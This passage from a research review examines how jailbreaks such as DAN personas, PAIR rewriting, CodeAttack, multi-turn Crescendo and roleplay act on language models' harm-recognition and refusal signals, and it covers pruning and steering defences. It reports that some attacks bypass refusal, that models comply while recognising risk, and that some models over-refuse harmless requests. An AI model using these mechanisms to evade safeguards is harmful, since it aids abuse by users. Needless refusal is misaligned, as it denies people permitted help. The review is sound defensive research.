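Orgad and colleagues also tested whether a pruned model can still identify harmful requests and explain why they are harmful. They gave Llama 8B and Qwen 14B harmful requests and harmless counterparts, asked whether each was harmful, and asked for explanations of the harm. Another model rated each explanation from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
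|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers under attack (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Requests for an explanation refused | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Requests for a yes-or-no judgment refused | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |

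As the last two rows show, the pruned models refused almost every request for an explanation, and Qwen refused most requests for a yes-or-no judgment. Orgad and colleagues therefore bypassed refusal before measuring the labels and explanations. They interpret the refusals as blocking abilities that the models still have.

The abilities do weaken somewhat. Llama still labelled all the harmful requests as harmful, but it also gave that label to about a third of the harmless ones. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of request fell from 98.5% to 84%. Qwen's average fell from 99.5% to 89%, and the score for its explanations dropped by more than a quarter of the scale. These losses are still small compared with the near-total loss of harmful answers under attack. A model can therefore lose most of its ability to write harmful text and still tell harmful requests from harmless ones fairly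 well.

Retraining shows that the pruned models keep knowledge of harmful subjects too. After fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples, they regained part of their ability to write harmful answers, though many of the new answers were laid out as instructions with no usable content. Orgad does not regard the method as unlearning, which is meant to erase knowledge, because she expected the models to keep it.

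Refusal depends on different weights from harmful answers. When Orgad and colleagues deleted weights that support refusal, the models gave harmful answers more readily. The weight sets for harmful answers, refusal, explanation and detection barely overlapped, with every Jaccard index below 0.033. The few weights behind harmful answers are also spread across more layers than those behind refusal. Deleting the refusal weights in just five to seven consecutive layers had about the same effect as deleting them everywhere. For harmful answers, a comparable effect required deleting weights in half of Llama's layers, and no half of either Qwen model's layers was enough.

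The abilities are not independent, even though their weights overlap little. Deleting refusal weights also damaged recognition. Qwen then labelled only 18% or 63% of harmful requests as harmful, depending on the method, while Llama labelled many more harmless requests as harmful. Orgad and colleagues could not isolate weights for recognition in Llama. When they pruned enough to weaken recognition, trivia accuracy and coherence also fell, which suggests that recognising harm depends on Llama's general understanding of language.

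### Separability and training

Orgad and colleagues argue that safety training makes harmful answers separable from a model's other abilities. They pruned OLMo 3 7B at six stages of training and recorded how much harmfulness they could remove while losing at most 10 points of trivia accuracy. They could disable refusal only in the chat versions.

| Stage | Harmfulness removed, jailbreak alone | Harmfulness removed, refusal also disabled |
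|---|---|---|
| First stage of pretraining | 47% | |
| Second stage | 55% | |
| Long-document stage | 78% | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Preference training | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

With the jailbreak alone, separability rises at every stage. But pruning can make a model refuse more often, which lowers the harmfulness score without removing the model's ability to write harmful text. The right-hand column, which excludes most of this effect, shows that much of the apparent separability after supervised fine-tuning depends on refusal, and that a deeper change appears with preference training.

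The size of that change depends on how much loss of trivia accuracy one accepts. OLMo answers only 33 to 45% of the trivia questions correctly before pruning, so 10 points is a large loss. With a limit of five points, the figures for the three chat versions are 39%, 83% and 73%. An earlier analysis set the limit at 10% of the original accuracy, or about 4.4 points for these models. The figures were then 29%, 37% and 29%, so preference training made little difference at that stricter limit.

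Results from other models give partial support. With a five-point limit and the jailbreak alone, pruning removed 92% of harmfulness in Llama's chat version and 48% in its base version. The Qwen base models were almost as separable as the chat versions, but they already used refusal-like language in 40 to 48% of their replies, so their pretraining data may have included safety material. Mistral 7B's chat version, which had no explicit safety training, lost 90% of its harmfulness with a 10-point limit but only 40% once refusal was disabled. Separability also depended on model size. Qwen2.5 1.5B was not separable, the 7B version was separable but with considerable side effects, and the two larger versions did best.

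These comparisons can't isolate safety training as the cause. OLMo's second stage already included some safety data without producing much separability, and Orgad said in the talk that it is very hard to distinguish the effect of alignment from that of further training. The OLMo experiment also measures only how separable harmful answers are from other abilities. Testing whether malware and hate speech come to share more weights during training would require running the cross-category test at each stage.

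### Shared production, separate judgments

A model can use the same weights to produce different kinds of harmful answers even if it classifies each kind of harm separately. Pace and colleagues found that the directions for different harm categories in OLMo never merge, but they measured activations while the model read requests. Activations can differ even when they depend on the same weight. Suppose a weight s multiplies the input, which is (1, 0) for weapons and (0, 1) for hate. The outputs (s, 0) and (0, s) are at right angles, yet setting s to zero removes both.

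Pruning also can show only that harmful answers need the shared weights, not that those weights are enough to produce them. Suppose a malware answer needs weights S and A, and a hateful answer needs S and B. Deleting the set chosen from malware, {S, A}, stops both answers because both need S. The model would pass the cross-category test even though A and B are each needed for only one kind of harm. Orgad and colleagues tested each set on a category it was not chosen from, so the test is well suited to finding S but not A or B.

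A similar experiment on how models recognise harmful requests would give more direct evidence of how they represent kinds of harm. Researchers could find the weights that help a model judge malware requests harmful, delete those it doesn't also need for understanding legitimate requests about malware, and test whether it still recognises hateful requests as harmful. If it didn't, the two judgments would depend on shared weights, but if only its judgment of malware got worse, they would be at least partly separate.

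The experiment would need harmless requests on the same subjects, because a model that answers "no" to everything would also appear not to recognise harm. After Orgad and colleagues deleted Qwen's detection weights, it labelled none of the harmful requests as harmful and answered "no" to nearly all requests, both harmful and harmless. Such a model may still represent harm internally and have lost only the ability to answer "yes". Researchers should also check whether a probe at the end of the instruction can still distinguish harmful hate requests from their harmless counterparts. Qwen 14B would be a better place to start than Llama 8B, where recognition could not be removed without damaging the model's general use of language.

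## Three jailbreak families measured on harmfulness and refusal

Orgad and colleagues had to delete weights to separate a model's ability to recognise harm from its ability to write harmful text, but a jailbreak changes only the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks bypass refusal while leaving the harmfulness signal in place, whereas others may suppress the model's recognition of harm. In July 2026, Chua and colleagues compared three families of jailbreak and found that they differ in which signal they lower.

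### Harmfulness on one axis, refusal on the other

Chua and colleagues measured how far each prompt's activation at the end of the instruction lies along the harmfulness direction, and how far its activation just after the instruction lies along the refusal direction. Plain harmful requests score high on both measures, and harmless requests score low on both.

One attack represents each family. DAN asks the model to play a persona without rules, PAIR uses a second language model to reword the request, and CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task. In Llama 3.1 8B, they fall in different parts of the plane:

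| Prompt | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| Persona (DAN) | High | Low |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | Below zero | Active |
| Code (CodeAttack) | Near zero | Near zero |
| Harmless request | Low | Low |

The persona attack therefore bypasses refusal. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) examines this possibility by intervening on a model's internal states. The code attack suppresses the model's recognition of harm, and nothing later in the prompt triggers refusal.

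Rewritten requests scored lower on harmfulness than harmless requests did in nearly every layer. Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewriting makes them resemble educational or safety-related questions. The effect is strongest in the first and last few layers. The first layers have done little processing, so part of the effect probably comes from the wording itself.

In Qwen2.5 7B, code prompts again overlap with harmless ones, but persona and rewritten prompts both score moderate to high on both axes, with persona prompts closer to plain harmful requests. In a separate layer-by-layer analysis, rewritten prompts have negative harmfulness scores in Qwen too. That analysis uses cosine similarities, so the two measures may not share the same zero point. The position of the rewritten prompts is therefore less certain than that of the code prompts.

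### Why does rewriting work if refusal is active?

Chua and colleagues state that successful attacks suppress refusal, which fits the persona and code attacks but not rewriting. Their abstract makes the weaker claim that jailbreaks suppress either refusal or harmfulness. This claim fits all three families, but it doesn't explain why the model answers a rewritten request when its refusal signal is still active and should make it refuse.

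The simplest explanation is that prompts the model refused may be keeping the average refusal score high, if the plotted group includes them. PAIR's average score against Llama was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of its prompts did not get a fully harmful answer. Plotting only the prompts that worked would show whether this explanation is right.

The refusal direction may also reflect a request's subject. Chua and colleagues extracted their directions from 300 harmful AdvBench requests and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a dataset of ordinary conversations. Those two sets differ in subject as well as in whether the model refuses them. A rewritten request about poison could score high on the refusal direction because it is still about poison.

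Alternatively, refusal may depend on the sum of both signals, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 3. A plain harmful request that scores 2 on each is refused, but a persona prompt that scores 2 on harmfulness and 0.5 on refusal falls below the threshold, as does a rewritten prompt that scores −0.5 and 2. This rule would also fit the steering experiments, because a large enough push along either direction would cause a refusal. Researchers could test it by raising the harmfulness score of rewritten prompts and checking whether the refusals return.

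### The two signals at different depths

In Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions are entangled at layer 12 and nearly independent at layer 27 of 32. This affects how much two scores can reveal. If two directions of length one have a cosine similarity of c, moving an activation by a along the first changes its score on the second by

ac

With c = 0.5, an attack that lowers an activation's harmfulness score by 4 also lowers its refusal score by 2, even if it does nothing else to refusal. With c near 0, the refusal score barely changes. Chua and colleagues drew Llama's plane at layer 27, where this side effect is small. They found much the same pattern at other layers, with persona prompts activating the harmfulness direction from layer 12 to layer 28 and code prompts staying near zero throughout.

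The cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions varies across layers differently in other models than in Llama. In Qwen, it stays between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network, with no peak in the middle layers comparable to Llama's. When the directions are computed from the models' replies, the similarity falls from 0.45 to 0.27 between layers 12 and 27 in Llama but rises from 0.42 to 0.69 in Qwen. An attack could therefore appear to lower only one signal in one model but both in another, just because the directions overlap more in the second model.

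### Jailbreaks that lower perceived harmfulness

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, had already looked for signs that jailbreaks suppress a model's recognition of harm, across a wider range of attacks. They tried 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests in four chat models and analysed the types that worked. To find the harmfulness direction, they compared each harmful request with a harmless version that ChatGPT wrote using most of the same words. Differences in style should therefore affect the result less than in a comparison with UltraChat.

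Successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness score in most of the models. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B, but its size did not predict how well an attack worked. Embedding the request in a series of poetry tasks caused one of the largest drops but worked on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B. An "evil confidant" persona caused a smaller drop in Qwen1.5 14B and worked on 97% of requests. This result fits Chua and colleagues' finding that persona attacks leave harmfulness high.

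Ball and colleagues measured harmfulness at the tag that closes the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly a refusal signal. The drop in measured harmfulness could therefore reflect a weaker refusal signal rather than weaker recognition of harm. Ball and colleagues knew of this problem and repeated the analysis with an average over all the tokens in the prompt. They got similar results, though the drop was smaller in every model except MPT. But many jailbreaks surround the request with harmless text, which lowers the average even if the model still recognises the harmful part.

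Ball and colleagues also computed a vector for each jailbreak type by taking the activations of harmful requests with the jailbreak and subtracting those of the same requests without it. Subtracting one type's vector while the model ran usually stopped the other types too. On attacks that had all succeeded before, the average success rate fell below 14% for every vector, compared with 57 to 71% for random vectors. They take this as a sign that the jailbreak types share a mechanism. However, subtracting any of these vectors moves the activation back towards that of a plain harmful request, which the model refuses, so one vector could stop attacks that work in different ways.

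*JailbreakLens* (2024) likewise concludes that jailbreaks mainly make harmful prompts appear less harmful to a model, though to varying degrees. In Llama 2 7B, some prompts produced by gradient-based optimisation still led to a high probability of refusal words, which suggests that the model had detected the harm.

### Recognition after the answer has begun

Chua and colleagues also measured harmfulness in the replies. To get harmful replies for computing the harmfulness direction, they ablated the refusal direction while the model wrote. In Llama's layers 8 to 28, replies to persona and rewritten prompts lay strongly along the harmfulness direction, much like other harmful replies. The model can therefore represent its own answer as harmful even when it did not represent the rewritten request that way.

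This makes sense, because an attacker can disguise the question but still wants a usable answer. It also means "recognition" may require little more than detecting the subject of plainly harmful text. The recovery was weaker for CodeAttack, whose replies activated the direction only moderately. Chua and colleagues describe these replies inconsistently, sometimes as partly recognised and sometimes as grouped with harmless ones.

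*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) also reports that models have latent safety signals while generating text, but that the aim of producing coherent text often overrides them. It proposes checking a random 20% of the generation steps and stopping the reply if one looks unsafe. Because the checks use a safety-enhanced version of the model, their success may partly reflect that extra training rather than signals in the original model.

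A model can recognize a disguised harmful request after it has started to answer, as happened in an Anthropic case study from March 2025. The user had disguised the word "bomb" as a series of initials. Claude 3.5 Haiku assembled the word letter by letter, using separate features for different parts of the output, and never represented the whole word before writing it. Once it had written the word, the two most relevant harm features reached only about 30% and 10% of their activation on a direct request. After Claude had started a sentence about making a bomb, features specific to that request reached roughly 80%.

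Even then, the probability that Claude would start refusing at that point was only about 5%. It finished the sentence and refused at the start of the next one. When the researchers switched off features that mark a new sentence, and let this change affect attention, Claude kept complying. The same attack therefore went from suppressing recognition to bypassing refusal within a few words. This is one prompt in one model, but it shows why labelling a whole jailbreak as one or the other can be misleading.

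Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a failed variant of the attack that shows the opposite mistake. Claude refused it, but the bomb-making features that drove its refusal of the direct request were not active. When the researchers changed the question to how to *detect* a bomb, Claude still refused, and its reply wrongly implied that the user wanted to create one. A refusal therefore doesn't prove that a request is harmful, or that the model has understood what is harmful about it. Chen and Lindsey present this result as preliminary, and their method could not identify the root cause of the refusal.

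A harm signal in the reply is also easier to detect than to turn into a refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies attacks that supply the opening of the model's answer. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a monitor that read the harm representation caught every harmful prompt under attack and raised no false alarms. Adding the harm direction to the model's activations during the reply restored refusal on 71 to 83% of harmful prompts at the best settings, but it also made the model refuse 40 to 50% of harmless ones.

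### Training the signals to rise together

HARC, a defence by Chua and colleagues, fine-tunes a model so that harmfulness and refusal rise together, both at the end of the prompt and in the reply. It also trains the model on example refusals and penalises changes to its behaviour on harmless prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, HARC lowered the average attack score from 0.430 to 0.092. Ordinary fine-tuning in the table uses the same data but only trains the model to reproduce the example replies to harmful and harmless prompts.

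| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (rewriting) | 0.470 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 0.655 | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| CodeAttack (code) | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.290 |
| Average attack score | 0.430 | 0.157 | 0.092 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |
| Harmless CoCoNot prompts refused | 7.4% | 27.5% | 8.1% |

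A language model rated each reply from 1 to 5, and Chua and colleagues calculated the attack score by rescaling the average rating to run from 0 to 1. The score is therefore not simply the share of attacks that succeed. It would be 0.5 if every reply got a 3 for engaging with the request without fully meeting it.

HARC's clearest advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is that the model refuses fewer harmless prompts. On XSTest, over-refusal fell to about a third of the original rate, and on CoCoNot it hardly changed. Results for larger models are less favourable. In Qwen2.5 72B, refusals of harmless CoCoNot prompts rose from 2.7% to 14.8%, although the average attack score fell from 0.523 to 0.148.

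Coupling also accounts for only part of the protection. On the three attacks used to compare versions of HARC, the refusal examples and the penalty alone lowered Llama's average score from 0.492 to 0.233, and adding coupling at both positions lowered it to 0.120. The refusal examples and the penalty thus produced about 70% of the improvement in Llama, compared with about half in Qwen2.5 7B.

HARC barely improved resistance to CodeAttack, as the attack's position in the plane would suggest. Chua and colleagues explain that coupling strengthens a signal in proportion to how active it already is, and code prompts activate neither direction. But they did not train on CodeAttack prompts, so this can't be the direct reason. More likely, HARC strengthens the link between a harm signal and refusal, and prompts that produce no harm signal don't activate that link. DAN would be a natural test of this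 idea because it leaves harmfulness high. HARC moved DAN prompts towards plain harmful ones in the plane, but DAN was not among the four attacks used to measure the defence's success.

Anyone with access to the weights can undo HARC by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains several refusal directions, so that an attack has to suppress all of them. In Llama 3 8B, adding any one of three such directions cut compliance below 10%, and none of the tested jailbreaks suppressed every direction at once.

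### Attacks spread over several turns

A conversation can also approach a harmful goal gradually, through messages that each look harmless. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (September 2026), Husieva and Alvarez studied three automated systems that generate such conversations (Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming) in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They computed harmfulness directions from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless goals on matching topics, then tested the directions on conversations built around new goals.

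The directions separated attacks from harmless conversations better in later turns, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack. They also separated them best when the model had the whole conversation in context, not just the latest message. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks don't succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

Their measure can't fully support that conclusion, because AUROC compares attacks with harmless conversations, while suppression is a drop relative to direct harmful requests. If direct requests score 10 for harmfulness, attacks score 4 and harmless conversations score between 0 and 2, the AUROC is 1 even though the attacks have lowered the harmfulness score by 60%. This difference also explains how Ball and colleagues could find a lower signal while Husieva and Alvarez find a clear one.

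The test goals also make separation easier because the harmless ones, such as the location of the Hollywood Walk of Fame and the net worth of Scrooge McDuck, differ in subject from the harmful ones. Later messages in an attack also tend to state its aim more explicitly, which Husieva and Alvarez suggest may explain the improvement. The harmfulness directions for different attack systems had low to moderate cosine similarity, so part of each direction may represent an attack's style.

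They also found that the harmfulness direction was only weakly aligned with a second direction, which they call refusal-related. This second direction separates successful attacks from failed ones. It is a rough stand-in for the refusal direction in Chua and colleagues' plane, because an attack can also fail when the model gives a useless answer without refusing.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found an apparently opposite pattern. They took the final harmful answers from five Crescendo attacks and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model received. When the model received more of the earlier turns, a probe classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. Replacing the conversation with a direct statement of the goal made the same tokens look more harmful to the probe.

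Husieva and Alvarez measure the attacker's messages, which may become more explicit, while Bullwinkel and colleagues measure the model's answer, which may seem ordinary because of the earlier conversation. If Bullwinkel and colleagues are right, the recognition that Chua and colleagues found during replies to single prompts could fade in a long conversation. But Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes only on single exchanges, and acknowledge that the probes may respond to something other than harmfulness.

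### Results by harm category

Chua, Ball, Husieva and their co-authors all group their results by attack or model, not by kind of harm, so we can't tell from their averages whether a persona suppresses recognition of harm for hate speech but leaves it intact for weapons. The choice of requests could also account for some differences between attacks. Chua and colleagues tested the defence on prompts from each attack's own published set, and those sets may cover different mixtures of harm.

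Bullwinkel and colleagues come closest to a breakdown. They ran up to 20 automated Crescendo attacks on each of ten requests, against Llama 3 8B and a version of it hardened against jailbreaks. Seven of the requests fall under the five recurring policy categories:

| Request | Category | Success, original | Success, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story promoting sexual exploitation of children | Sexual | 100% | 94.4% |
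| Phishing email | Cyber | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Propaganda inciting violence against a group | Hate | 76.5% | 72.2% |
| Blog post promoting self-harm | Self-harm | 68.8% | 38.5% |
| Guide to engineering a pathogen | Weapons | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| Molotov cocktail manual | Weapons | 55.6% | 7.1% |
| Converting a firearm to automatic fire | Weapons | 52.9% | 62.5% |

These success rates don't show whether an attack suppressed the model's recognition of harm or bypassed its refusal. They are also weak evidence about the categories themselves, because most categories have only one request. In the hardened model, success rates for the three weapons requests range from 7.1% to 62.5%, a wider gap than the one between hate and self-harm.

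Activations also differed between weapons requests. For the Molotov cocktail, the share of the answer that the probe classified as harmful fell sharply once the model received a second turn. For the firearm it did not, perhaps because the probe's training data contained few similar examples. A proper comparison would apply the same attacks to many requests in each category and plot each category separately. It would also need a harmfulness axis that works equally well for every category before any attack. Otherwise, a low score for hate speech might mean that the axis fits that category poorly, not that the attack hid the harm.

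## Roleplay prompts that leave harm recognition intact

Chua and colleagues found that persona prompts lower Llama 3.1 8B's refusal score but leave its harmfulness score high. However, persona prompts also differ from plain requests in length, style and subject, any of which could shift the scores. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (posted August 2026, revised October), Chowdhury, Chang and Li controlled for such differences by pairing every harmful request with a harmless counterpart and putting both into the same roleplay.

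### Twins with and without the roleplay

The harmful requests come from AdvBench and HarmBench. Chowdhury, Chang and Li wrote a twin for each request by hand, keeping the topic, the grammatical form and the kind of output requested. They also wrote four roleplay contexts, each with a persona, a scenario and further instructions. They gave each model both twins, as plain requests and inside each context. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and the October revision added Qwen3 14B.

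The analysis covers only harmful requests that a model refused when asked plainly. In most cases the roleplay reversed the refusal. The requests that a model still refused form a small comparison group, mostly from one or two of the four contexts. Qwen3 refused none under roleplay, so it has no comparison group. The comparison is also flawed because the plain prompts included a system message that the roleplay prompts lacked.

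### Retention and transfer

The two measures start from the average difference between harmful requests and their twins, first for plain requests (r) and then inside the roleplay (d):

r = mean(harmful, plain) − mean(harmless, plain)

d = mean(harmful, roleplay) − mean(harmless, roleplay)

The share of the plain difference that survives the roleplay is

share = (d·r) / ‖r‖²

A share of 1 means the difference along r is as large as it was without the roleplay, and a share of 0 means none of it is left. Chowdhury and colleagues call the share "harmfulness retention" when the activations come from the tokens of the request, and "refusal transfer" when they come from the template tokens just before the answer.

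Here is an example with invented numbers and only two dimensions:

| Invented averages | Harmful | Harmless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the request, plain | (5, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 0) |
| At the request, roleplay | (6, 5) | (3, 3) | (3, 2) |
| Before the answer, plain | (7, 2) | (2, 2) | (5, 0) |
| Before the answer, roleplay | (3, 6) | (2.5, 5) | (0.5, 1) |

Retention is (3 × 4 + 2 × 0) / 16 = 0.75, and transfer is (0.5 × 5 + 1 × 0) / 25 = 0.1. The real values, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers, look much like this:

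| Model and benchmark | Retention, refusal reversed | Retention, still refused | Transfer, refusal reversed | Transfer, still refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AdvBench | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B, AdvBench | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
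| Gemma 2 9B, HarmBench | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 14B, HarmBench | 0.88 | – | 0.09 | – |

Retention is almost the same whether or not the roleplay worked, so it can't explain why some attempts succeeded. This fits Ball and colleagues' finding that the drop in a jailbreak's harmfulness score does not predict its success. Transfer is only 0.26 to 0.40 when the model still refused, and it is a further 0.15 to 0.21 lower when the roleplay reversed the refusal. Most of the fall from 1 therefore happens even when the roleplay fails.

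The gap in transfer persisted, at 0.22 to 0.45, when Chowdhury and colleagues used the same plain difference r for both groups and left out contexts with few surviving refusals. They found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 70B with one of the contexts, where transfer was 0.07 for requests the model answered harmfully and 0.17 for those it still refused.

A low share can mean that the difference between the twins has shrunk or that it now points in another direction. At the request, the difference kept 88 to 100% of its plain length and had a cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.90 with r. Just before the answer, it had shrunk to 17 to 42% of its plain length and turned further from r, with a cosine similarity of 0.29 to 0.66.

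Low transfer alone is unsurprising. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the template cluster by whether the model will refuse. In a successful roleplay the model usually answers both twins, so their activations should be similar there. The last quarter of the layers is also close to the point where the model chooses its first word. Transfer may therefore mostly reflect what the model is about to do, and only an intervention can show whether the weaker signal helps cause the answer.

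### Restoring the signal

The simplest intervention adds the missing difference, r − d, to the activations just before the answer. At the best settings, Llama then refused every harmful request in every roleplay context. Refusal rates reached 71 to 100% in Qwen2.5 and 76 to 100% in Gemma, depending on the context and benchmark. In Qwen3, the edit raised refusals by about 100 percentage points in some contexts but by only 0.2 in another. These figures are optimistic because Chowdhury and colleagues tested the edit on the same requests they had used to compute it and choose its settings.

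The August version adds a stricter test using requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered harmfully in the roleplay. Using about half of these requests, Chowdhury and colleagues computed how the full roleplay changes the difference between the twins, compared with a control version of the same context. They then subtracted that change from the activations for the other half. On average, refusals rose from 0.6% to 78.6%, and harmful answers fell by 73.6 points. The increase in refusals ranged from 53 points for Qwen2.5 to 98 points for Llama, both on AdvBench. Random vectors of the same size changed the average by at most 1.2 points.

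The position of the edit mattered a lot. Applying the same vector to the last five tokens of the request, instead of to the template, raised refusals by only 1.8 points. This is good evidence that the roleplay acts on a signal just before the answer, though the model could still build that signal from information at the request.

Chowdhury and colleagues also split the vector into a part along r and a part perpendicular to it. With weaker, fixed settings, the whole vector raised refusals by 42.5 points, the part along r by 38.3 and the perpendicular part by 4.5. Most of the effect therefore comes from restoring the difference that normally separates a refused request from its harmless counterpart.

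If the edit restored only the link between harm and refusal, the models should still answer the harmless twins. At the weaker settings they mostly did, with refusals of the twins rising by 8 points. A related experiment in the October revision, which undid only the effect of the scenario, gave less selective results on 258 pairs from AdvBench:

| Model | Increase in refusals, harmful requests | Increase in refusals, harmless twins |
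|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 points | 34 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75 points | 87 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36 points | 14 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 14 points | 0.3 points |

Gemma's result looks like a general push towards refusal. The results for Llama and Qwen2.5 are more selective, but a general push could produce them too if harmful requests start closer to the threshold for refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues had reserved the 258 pairs for this kind of test, but 230 had already appeared in earlier analyses.

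The harmless twins are also less clearly harmless inside a roleplay. Before any edit, an automatic judge labelled 32 to 43% of the models' replies to them as harmful. The replies may have drifted into unsafe content, or the judge may have made mistakes. If the roleplay itself makes a harmless request look dangerous, some of the extra refusals are understandable. The activations for the harmful and harmless requests would also be closer together, so transfer could fall even if the signal for the harmful request did not weaken.

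### Three attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B

A more targeted experiment gave more selective results. Chowdhury and colleagues ran Llama on pairs of prompts, one with the scenario and one without. They then copied the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 from the run without the scenario into the run with it. On the 32 prompt pairs they had used to choose the heads, this lowered the rate of harmful answers by 81 percentage points. On the 258 pairs not used to choose the heads, it lowered that rate by 56 points and raised the refusal rate by 63.

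Replacing the outputs of all the attention heads in that layer lowered harmful answers by only 37 points, so some of the other heads must have the opposite effect. Replacing the outputs of randomly chosen heads either had almost no effect or raised harmful answers by 16 points. Copying the three heads' outputs from prompts with the scenario into prompts without it raised harmful answers by 20.5 points.

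Refusals of the harmless twins rose only from 0.4% to 0.8%. Steering adds the same vector to every prompt, but this swap gives each request outputs computed from its own wording. Harmful requests get outputs from prompts that Llama is more likely to refuse, while harmless ones get outputs from prompts it would answer anyway. This makes the result better evidence than steering for a route through which information about harm affects refusal.

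The experiment doesn't show what the heads compute. Rewording the instructions changed the effect of the swap in ways that did not match any single function, and Chowdhury and colleagues leave open whether the heads work through the signal that transfer measures. For the instructions that follow the request, an MLP in layer 10 and three heads in layer 12 had similar effects (33 and 30 points). Chowdhury and colleagues expected the MLP to act through those heads, but holding the heads' outputs fixed did not change the MLP's effect in a test with 32 pairs.

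### Effects that depend on the rest of the prompt

The effect of each part of a roleplay depends on what else is in the prompt. Each part raised harmful answers by 4 to 13 points on average when added alone to a plain request, but by up to 47 points when the prompt already contained another part. The judge marked about 16% of the replies in this experiment as uncertain. Even in the worst case, these replies would not reverse the largest increases, but they could change how the parts seem to interact.

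The internal edits depend on context too. The table shows how harmful answers changed, in percentage points, when Chowdhury and colleagues undid one part's effect on the activations just before the answer:

| Effect undone | Persona in the prompt | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | No | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Scenario | Yes | −14.1 | −68.1 | −10.1 | +0.4 |
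| Later instructions | No | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Later instructions | Yes | +1.6 | −10.4 | −4.1 | +2.6 |

In every model except Gemma, undoing the scenario's effect makes much less difference when the prompt also has a persona, possibly because the rest of the roleplay is enough to keep the refusal signal weak. If so, a defence that corrects for one feature of a roleplay could fail when others are present.

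### How much recognition survives?

High retention doesn't necessarily show that the model still recognizes the harm, because text that a roleplay adds after the request can't affect the activations at the request. If a roleplay added text only after the request and left everything before it unchanged, retention would be exactly 1, no matter how thoroughly the added text disguised the request's purpose. Chua and colleagues measured the harmfulness score at the end of the whole instruction, so this objection applies less to their result for persona prompts.

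The roleplay also leaves the wording of the request unchanged. A harmful request and its twin contain different words, which affect the activations with or without the roleplay. So retention would probably be high even in a network with random weights, like the untrained OLMo checkpoint.

Both measures are also averages over groups of requests. Because the formula is linear in d, a group's retention is the average of the shares for its pairs. A retention of 0.8 could mean that every pair kept 80% of the difference, or that eight pairs in ten kept all of it and two lost it completely. A score for each request would show which is true. Asking the model inside the roleplay whether the request is harmful, as in the reply inversion task, would test whether the surviving difference still affects its judgment.

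Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing-but-Doing*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering, and had GPT-4o-mini check whether the reasoning recognised a safety risk. When the models played villains, their reasoning recognised a risk in 66% of cases for Qwen3 32B, 64% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 54% for Qwen3 8B. Across all villain cases, Qwen3 32B gave a harmful answer 86% of the time and DeepSeek 84%. For each of these two models, the two percentages add up to about 150%, so the model must have recognised the risk and complied anyway in at least about half of the cases.

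Qin and colleagues also state that in 92% of successful villain cases, the model identified the harm in its reasoning and then justified the answer. That can't be true of Qwen3 32B, because even if it complied every time it noted a risk, those cases would make up only 77% of its harmful answers. A model's activations may also represent a risk that its written reasoning doesn't mention, so the cases with no mention of risk aren't necessarily failures of recognition.

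Chowdhury and colleagues don't report results by harm category. In their closest test, they applied the vector from one benchmark to the other, which raised refusals by an average of 40 points. The signal that the roleplay weakens is therefore not specific to one set of requests, but both benchmarks mix many kinds of harm. With enough twins in each category, researchers could calculate retention and transfer for each category, then test whether a vector computed from weapons requests also restores refusal of hateful ones.

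## Harmful requests in low-resource languages

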